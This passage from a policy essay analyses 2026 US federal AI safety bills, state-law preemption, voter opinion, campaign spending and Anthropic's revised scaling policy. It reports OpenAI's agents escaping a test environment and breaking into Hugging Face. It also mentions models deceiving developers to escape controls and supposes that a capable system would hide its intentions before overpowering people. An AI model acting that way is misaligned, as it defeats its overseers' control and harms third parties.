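In return, Obernolte offered federal rules for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a licensed outside auditor with access to unredacted records would check their work every six months. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. The draft would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a regulator and give it $100 million a year. Until then, CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, had tested models only with the companies' consent.

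Trahan's side of the deal was a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people used AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. The federal audits and transparency rules would expire after the same three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The states would therefore give up their powers temporarily, but Congress could extend the ban without asking them.

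### Bullock's objection

Bullock works on catastrophic risks from AI and badly wanted a federal law. He described the draft as a compromise "in the truest sense of the phrase, which means that everyone hates it." He called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought passing it as written would do more harm than good.

Bullock's main objection was to the words "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption law had used. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would preempt any state law with some connection to AI. It is broader than the federal anti-spam law's "expressly regulates", which preempts a state law only if its text names the forbidden subject. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law did, however it was worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain pig meat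 as an order to slaughterhouses that federal law did not let California give.

The draft left rules about how AI is used to the states. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm in conversations with children looks like such a rule, but if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might call it a rule about development and strike it down. Bullock thought this might happen to Idaho's chatbot law. He was almost certain that the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data and parts of a Texas law against building systems intended to make illegal deepfakes. None of these laws has much to do with catastrophic risk, and each has supporters who would fight to keep it.

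He worried even more about losing state laws that nobody had written yet. The California, New York and Illinois laws were supposed to be a foundation. As AI became more dangerous, he expected states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. States had also found it much easier than Congress to pass anything. A federal law that looked good in 2026 might therefore block the laws that would otherwise have replaced it.

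The federal half of the bargain also had a gap. CAISI could fine a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. It was unclear, though, whether the company had to do anything if the auditor found its precautions inadequate. A clever agency might have found a way to make it act, but Bullock noted that courts had become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Trahan's office signalled that it might close the gap.

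Bullock proposed that states give up their laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting in exchange for federal rules on the same three subjects. He thought most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

Even on those subjects, the June draft was not clearly an even exchange. Its auditing rules were stronger than Illinois's because federal officials could license auditors and write rules about conflicts of interest. But it gave companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois allowed 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum found that it also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, which the state laws covered. Even when federal and state rules cover the same subjects, someone has to decide whether better audits are worth slower reports.

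### The case for paying the price

Bullock also made the strongest argument for a federal law, which is that AI might require serious regulation within two years and only the federal government has the staff, money and legal authority to do it well. Officials can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so they have to start building it before they are sure they will need it. Under the June draft, for example, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard for published safety plans. It could then have rejected a plan as cursory as xAI's, which California can't easily do.

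This works only if the department is willing to act. Bullock noted that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Federal inaction would be particularly harmful under preemption because states could not pass new laws to make up for it, though their attorneys general would keep some power to enforce the federal ones. Bullock answered that the department would already have the legal powers it needed if an accident or a new administration changed officials' minds.

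Industry argued mainly for uniform rules across the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is a poor measure of the cost of complying with different state laws. It also depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

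Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a better example at a debate on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. That conflict is real, but it has nothing to do with frontier safety. The three frontier laws are so alike that OpenAI wrote a single framework for all of them. The patchwork of state laws causes the least trouble in frontier safety, where safety advocates have the most to lose.

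Most of the safety groups that spoke up in June rejected the deal. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Under a ceiling, New York could not keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal law allowed 15 days. ARI had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, from 42 states wrote that technology companies would use the clause in court to attack state laws.

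Trahan's concession did not guarantee that the bill would pass either. She had offered something her own side valued highly, but could not be sure that the other side would deliver the votes. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry groups, labour and civil society. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) adds that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. House Democratic leaders were also preparing their own AI agenda.

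### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, the sponsors came back with a better bill. They split most of the draft into separate bills, partly because the whole package would have needed to go through as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors.

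The new preemption clause was close to Bullock's one-for-one exchange. The bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep general laws, rules for people who use AI, and laws protecting children. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

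The federal rules had also improved. The reporting deadline fell from 15 days to 72 hours, and the list of serious incidents now included a model deceiving its developer. A company would have 14 days to tell its auditor how it would respond to a critical report. The auditor would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate, and the company would have to include that opinion in its report to the Commerce Department. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model, and a company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day. This power was a limited version of the release ban the state bills had lost.

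The same section would have stopped every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers had reason to want this after the June export controls. It would have given them a hearing and a judge, which is fair, but the country would have relied on one cabinet secretary to act in time.

Bullock had publicly said that the June draft should not pass, but he called the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He still wanted some flaws fixed. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had worked on SB 1047, found it meaningfully better than the draft. Both comments on the revised bill come from *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that leaves out people who disliked the bill. Even so, Bullock's reversal is good evidence that the changes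 were real.

The July clause was narrower than the June freeze, but it had no end date, whereas the freeze would have ended after three years. In 2031, a state could have required stricter audits under the June version, unless Congress had renewed the freeze, but not under the July version. Fiefia was still attacking the proposal in December for its three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI," though he could have made a stronger complaint about the July clause because it was permanent.

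The bill's clause on state laws would also have taken effect immediately, while the federal audits offered in exchange would have come later. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, praised the bill but wanted state laws to survive until their federal replacements were ready. Officials would have had 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors, and the largest companies would have had to hire one within a year of the first suitable licence. If everyone met those deadlines, full outside assessment could begin about eighteen months after the bill became law.

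Other parts of the federal half had become weaker. Under the June draft, outsiders would have judged whether the precautions of every developer with more than $500 million in revenue were adequate. The July bill reserved this for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Large companies below those thresholds would get a yearly compliance audit instead. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the new regulator would have fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the June draft, and would be "unprepared" and "underpowered". That undermines the argument from capacity, which was the best reason to accept preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

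The standard of adequacy is also peculiar, because auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $1 trillion in benefits could then pass with a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Few people would accept those odds from a nuclear plant. But the standard would at least require auditors to judge safety, which none of the state laws does.

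### The autumn talks

The Senate worked on a separate deal. In September its Republican leader, John Thune, was reviving an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Kyler's newspaper column *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (2026) describes the aim as a national framework that would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models do. This would have gone further than the state laws, whose sponsors had dropped most of their liability rules.

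Conditions looked favourable for federal AI legislation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and, in September, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down. But Trump mocked the idea and called the prospect of AI destroying the world a "hoax", while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said AI legislation could not be rushed. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

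In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would override some state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of disaster. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. So the offers to safety advocates were not steadily improving. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 1047's benefits in 2024, was now asking for preemption in exchange for weaker safety rules than Obernolte had accepted in July.

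### Three bills that spare stronger state laws

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A discussion draft followed in early December, when Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act.

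All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| Proposal | State laws that would go | Main federal safety rules in return |
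|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI regulation, for ten years (later five) | Essentially none |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date | The same, plus emergency orders |
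| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Outside evaluation and a power to block models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | None that are stronger | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | None that are stronger | Government testing, binding standards, liability |

The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model and, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even the companies' own staff used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities, or require people to stay involved in AI research.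 Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Passing the SAFE AI Act would be the first proper test of Yudkowsky's prediction about Congress, because federal officials would have to decide what a safe model is. The METR reviews suggest they would find this hard. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after signing, which would be December 2028 if the bill were signed in June 2027.

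None of these bills is law, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

The concession on state laws may be why Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking. He had wanted preemption from the start, and a federal floor gives industry much less of it. A company would have to follow the federal rule and then check every state for a stricter one. Deciding which state laws counted as "more protective" could also take lawyers years.

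### Was it right to refuse the early offers?

People who rejected preemption in 2025 and again in June 2026 can fairly say that waiting improved the terms. The moratorium was easy to refuse because it offered no safety rules. If Bullock was right about the June draft, that was easy to refuse too. An offer that would leave the public worse off should be turned down even if nothing better ever comes, so its critics didn't need to count on a better one.

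The July bill is the difficult case. Suppose an advocate values it at 5 and a later bill with a federal floor at 7, after allowing for the harm from the delay. Holding out is the better choice only if the later bill's chance of passing is more than five sevenths, or about 71 per cent, of the July bill's chance. Democratic control of Congress raises the later bill's chances, and the loss of Republican support lowers them. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. An advocate who expects very powerful AI by 2028 should value the later bill at less than 7, because it may arrive after the systems it was meant to control.

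Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the election result probably all contributed to the improvements in the table, and patience produced none of them. The next surprise could help the other side, for example if a recession made Congress reluctant to burden the industry. The improvements between June and July are more instructive because critics had more influence over them. Critics objected to particular words, and the sponsors changed those words within seven weeks. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that he had supported the first draft to develop a better bill. The consumer group Public Knowledge came to support the bill once the sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause. Bullock influenced the bill while saying plainly that nobody should pass it as it stood.

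The state laws gave the critics something to bargain with. If Congress had accepted the moratorium, Illinois could not have enforced its audit law, and Obernolte would have had less reason to offer federal audits in exchange for overriding it. Preemption is also hard to reverse, since restoring the states' powers would take another act of Congress, while a rejected bill can return in a few weeks. Both points favour refusing a doubtful offer early, when states are still passing laws and sponsors are still revising their bills.

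If safety advocates now refuse to accept any preemption of state laws in exchange for federal safety rules, they will probably have to offer something else. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with parts of the White House's March framework, such as its provisions on electricity costs, intellectual property and censorship, though he thought it might be hard to do this and still convince their constituents. Such concessions would at least leave both the federal safety rules and the state laws intact.

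## Do voters and campaigns push lawmakers towards AI safety?

What safety advocates must concede in a bargain depends partly on how much legislators fear voters. Hibbard's answer to Yudkowsky relied on a public movement strong enough to overrule wealthy organisations. By late 2026 most Americans were worried about AI and wanted the government to control it, but very few chose a candidate mainly for that reason. Political scientists have good explanations for this kind of gap between opinion and voting. There is also evidence that elected governments protect people very well from some kinds of disaster.

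### Why voters may not reward prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether American voters reward a government for preparing for disasters. They compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county with the county's vote for the president's party in elections from 1988 to 2004. Some counties always vote Republican and some often flood, so they looked at how each county's vote changed as its spending changed.

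The president's party gained votes where disaster relief spending rose, but not where preparedness spending did. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million on preparedness, which is consistent with politicians responding to what voters reward.

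The $15 figure comes from natural disasters such as floods and storms, so it shouldn't be applied to AI audits. Spending on preparedness was also so low that it might have won a few votes without a visible effect on county returns. But the explanation is plausible, because people who get a cheque after a flood know whom to thank, while people whose houses stay dry can't tell whether the levee worked or the river never rose. They can at least compare their town with a nearby one that has no levee. If an AI audit prevented a catastrophe that would have reached everybody, voters would have no unprotected place to compare with their own.

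The economist Mancur Olson gave a different reason for pessimism in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule is worth $1 billion in total to 100 million people and would cost five companies $100 million each. The rule is worth having, because its benefits are twice its costs. But each company would pay up to $100 million to stop it, while each citizen would gain only $10, too little to justify an afternoon of phoning legislators. Citizens also benefit from the rule if other people get it passed without their help. The companies therefore hire lobbyists, and most citizens do nothing.

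Fear of extinction changes this less than one might expect. If the rule is worth $100,000 to each citizen, and a $100 donation raises its chance of passing by one in a hundred million, the donor's own expected gain is a tenth of a cent. But the expected gain for all 100 million citizens together is $100,000, so the donation is a bargain for anyone who cares about strangers. Olson's argument is about self-interest, but many supporters of the movements Hibbard admired, such as civil rights and arms control, wanted more than their own share of the benefit.

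### What famines suggest

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. Rulers seldom starve, so a famine does a dictator little harm. An elected government has to face voters and a free press, and the press also tells it early where people are going hungry. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, but independent India has had nothing on that scale. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million. For about three years, its government kept the policies that caused the famine, while local officials exaggerated their harvests and no newspaper could contradict them.

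Critics have proposed exceptions, such as Malawi in 2002, but the general pattern of democracies avoiding famine is impressive. Sen also saw its limits. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine every eight years or so. Indian democracy prevented famine but tolerated chronic hunger, which gets less news coverage.

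This makes it doubtful that Sen's argument extends to a disaster without precedent. In a famine, crops fail and food prices rise before most of the victims die, which gives a government time to act. The government also knows a remedy: it can pay people to work on public projects so that they can buy food, which costs little for the number of lives it saves. Voters know what a famine is and whom to blame for one. In an AI catastrophe, ministers might learn only when everyone else does that their precautions were inadequate. Sen's argument does suggest that democracies will respond to the harms from AI that people can see, such as lost jobs, hacked hospitals and higher electricity bills.

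### What Americans think of AI

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled American adults in late September 2026 about the speed of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

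Small changes in a poll's wording can change the answers, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, each with a random sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 American adults. All five found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended a lot on the wording. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57 per cent said bad and 42 per cent good. Many of the people who felt both equally in Pew's survey would probably lean towards "good" if they had to choose.

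Questions about extinction are even more sensitive to wording. A Quinnipiac University poll in September asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. The Ipsos survey asked how high the risk was. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs and 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems. A third of the public is a surprisingly large share, but a politician who also wants to please the other two thirds has more reason to talk about jobs.

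The public also wants things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so a senator could cite the survey to support or oppose many AI bills.

Many voters also do not know which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Sen's mechanism depends on voters being able to punish a government by choosing a better one, and in October many did not see a better alternative.

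### Holding an opinion and voting on it

An NBC News exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that even more voters named other factors, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Their employer, the Center for AI Safety, campaigns for AI regulation, so it had reason to want a stronger result.

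*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October *New York Times*/Siena poll that asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5 per cent said AI or data centres. The two results are compatible, because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. Neither poll measures how many people changed their vote because of AI. For example, a lifelong Democrat who hates data centres belongs to the 56 per cent, but would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

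In some places voters did decide a question about AI directly. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and all but one went against the data centres. This is strong evidence that people will act on the subject when they can. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) is more sceptical, noting that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. The institute generally opposes regulation, but these points are fair. None of the measures dealt with how companies test their models. Data centres are easy for voters to object to because they are large and noisy and people blame them for higher electricity bills, whereas voters can't see an AI model deceiving its developer.

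### What the campaign money bought

Olson's argument predicts that the AI industry would raise money to fight regulation and that the public would struggle to match it. The prediction was half right. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. But Public First Action, which supports more government oversight, raised $80 million.

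Half of that $80 million came from Anthropic, so concentrated interests were funding both sides, and supporters of regulation depended heavily on a company that the regulation would cover. Supporters are better off with this money than with none. But Anthropic's own draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, so its idea of sufficient oversight may differ from the public's.

The industry's first big target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* says an affiliate of Public First Action supported him, but he lost. Candidates lose primaries for many reasons, so the money may not have beaten him. It could still have made other legislators afraid of being targeted, which is how a small group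 can influence hundreds of politicians by attacking one.

The threat became less convincing as the year went on. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis of campaign filings that *The Intercept* published days before the election. It found that the two largest AI networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. According to The Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026), the main pro-AI fund received no new donations from April to the end of September, as public distrust of AI grew. Walters's *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (2026) reports that the Democrats meanwhile spent more than $100 million on advertisements accusing Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies.

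In November, Leading the Future won mostly in races where its candidates were already safe. Its biggest gamble was on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost after receiving more than $2 million in support from the network. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls this the only competitive race it entered, though Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* lists two more losing Republicans, in North Carolina and Montana, who each received over $500,000 from the network. Tomorrow Together, a pro-regulation committee, won all six of its races. Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored AI regulation in Colorado, won a swing seat in the House. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will also enter the House.

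Six wins out of six is less impressive in a year when Democrats were winning in Texas and Kansas. If each of those candidates had an 80 per cent chance of winning anyway, all six would have won about a quarter of the time even if the committee had changed no votes. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, likewise treats AI as a newly prominent issue among many. In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report that the Republican technology consultant Evan Swarztrauber thought the party's association with "runaway AI" had hurt it, but still put the Iran war and its effects at home among the top factors.

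Elections can change policy even if AI moved few votes, because politicians act on what they believe about voters. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry money now that it has failed so publicly. Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, may be an example of the same effect. In November 2026 Newsom, whom Walters describes as a very likely presidential candidate, published a long report calling for tough oversight of AI, and he later offered to call a special session of California's legislature. He may have changed his mind because AI had changed a great deal in two years, but he evidently no longer expects calling for oversight to hurt him politically. California's budget still depends heavily on taxing people who have become rich from AI, so even a governor with no industry donors would have a reason to regulate the industry lightly.

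It is less clear that this pressure will produce rules to prevent catastrophe. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that the Democrats can keep voters' support only if their AI policies affect how voters feel in their daily lives. An audit of a company's plans for preventing loss of control will not do that. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the best odds of becoming law to bipartisan measures such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports. This fits Healy and Malhotra's findings about voters, because a parent can see what a chatbot has told a child. Safety advocates may therefore have to use issue trading and attach their rules to a bill that voters notice.

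### How an incident can open the way to a law

A visible failure can make a politician accept a stronger rule. The president in the opening example wanted an audit rule of strength 2 and would veto anything above 4. If an accident made having no rule look as bad to the president as a rule five points from that ideal, the president would sign anything up to 7. The senator with the deciding vote would already have accepted almost 8, so the House could get a rule of strength 7 instead of 4.

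Something like this happened with medicines. In 1937 an American company sold a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress had been arguing about a bill for a stronger drug law since 1933, and the deaths gave legislators a reason to finish it. The law passed in 1938 and made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

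Much larger disasters can have less effect on lawmakers. In September 2021, when Covid-19 had killed more than 600,000 Americans, the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress, which had already spent trillions of dollars on relief, provided very little of the money.

AI had a visible failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pointer adds that agents from major technology companies breached several other organisations' websites in the same period, including those of government agencies. Pew's survey and two of the others that Roser compared came before the break-in, so it did not create the public's distrust. It gave legislators a concrete case to discuss while they strengthened the federal bills, but it did not get any of them passed.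 WilmerHale wrote in late November that a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation and let lawmakers adopt more sweeping rules, so the firm evidently thought a larger shock could still make a difference. The July attack killed nobody, and most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

### If the first severe failure is the last

Waiting for incidents before making policy is dangerous if one of them could kill everyone. Suppose each serious failure has the same chance of doing so, and Congress acts only after people have survived three. If that chance is 1 per cent, people survive all three about 97 per cent of the time. If it is 20 per cent, they survive all three only about 51 per cent of the time. If Congress instead acted after one failure, people would survive to that point 80 per cent of the time. Public worry could therefore be valuable even before it leads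 to a law, because Congress might then act after fewer incidents.

The chance probably won't stay constant, because a more capable AI can do more damage. People have survived plenty of AI failures so far, which is evidence that the first serious one need not be the last. But a system capable of overpowering people would have a reason to avoid small, conspicuous crimes beforehand, so the useful warnings may all come from weaker systems. Legislators could also learn the wrong lesson from these warnings. After AI agents break into a computer system, for example, they might require better computer security and do nothing about why the agents attacked.

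Voters also can't react to failures that companies don't disclose. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review, but for now this is only a request.

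## Do companies or officials do better when they act without bargaining?

AI companies and government officials can act without waiting for a legislature, which could matter if people get only one warning about AI. A company can change its own policy in an afternoon, and a cabinet department can issue an order the same day. Both happened in 2026, which allows a fairer test of the complaint about democratic bargaining. The test must consider more than speed, because a fast decision can also be ignorant, short-lived or impossible for outsiders to challenge.

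### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that the brightest researchers would lead the field and be careful. Anthropic is probably the closest thing to what he had in mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI after disagreements that included its approach to safety, and by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the AI race, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

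Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, what gave the policy its force was Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

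The policy did affect the company's behaviour. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, as part of stricter safeguards that began in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and governments later made such frameworks compulsory. But Anthropic could also edit its own standard without anyone outside the company agreeing. In May 2025, it narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued, perhaps correctly, that the change made little difference to the risk because few employees could steal a model.

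On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. One reason was that its capability thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also complained that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It doubted that a company could meet the highest security levels alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

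The main argument against acting alone was that if one company paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Anthropic warned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic therefore listed what it would do itself separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

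Suppose a careful company's next model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause would cut this to 1 per cent. During the pause, a careless rival whose model has a 4 per cent chance takes the lead. If only the leading model matters, the pause has doubled the danger. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the company's own estimates. If every rival considers itself the careful one and reasons the same way, nobody pauses, even if everyone is sincere. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

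Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained their risks and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

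The policy is easy to change. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up. Anthropic lists three more versions by 26 May, making four in just over three months. Quick revision helps when a rule turns out to be wrong, but it also makes the policy a weak promise. Other companies were also loosening theirs, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

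### "Not a safe AI company"

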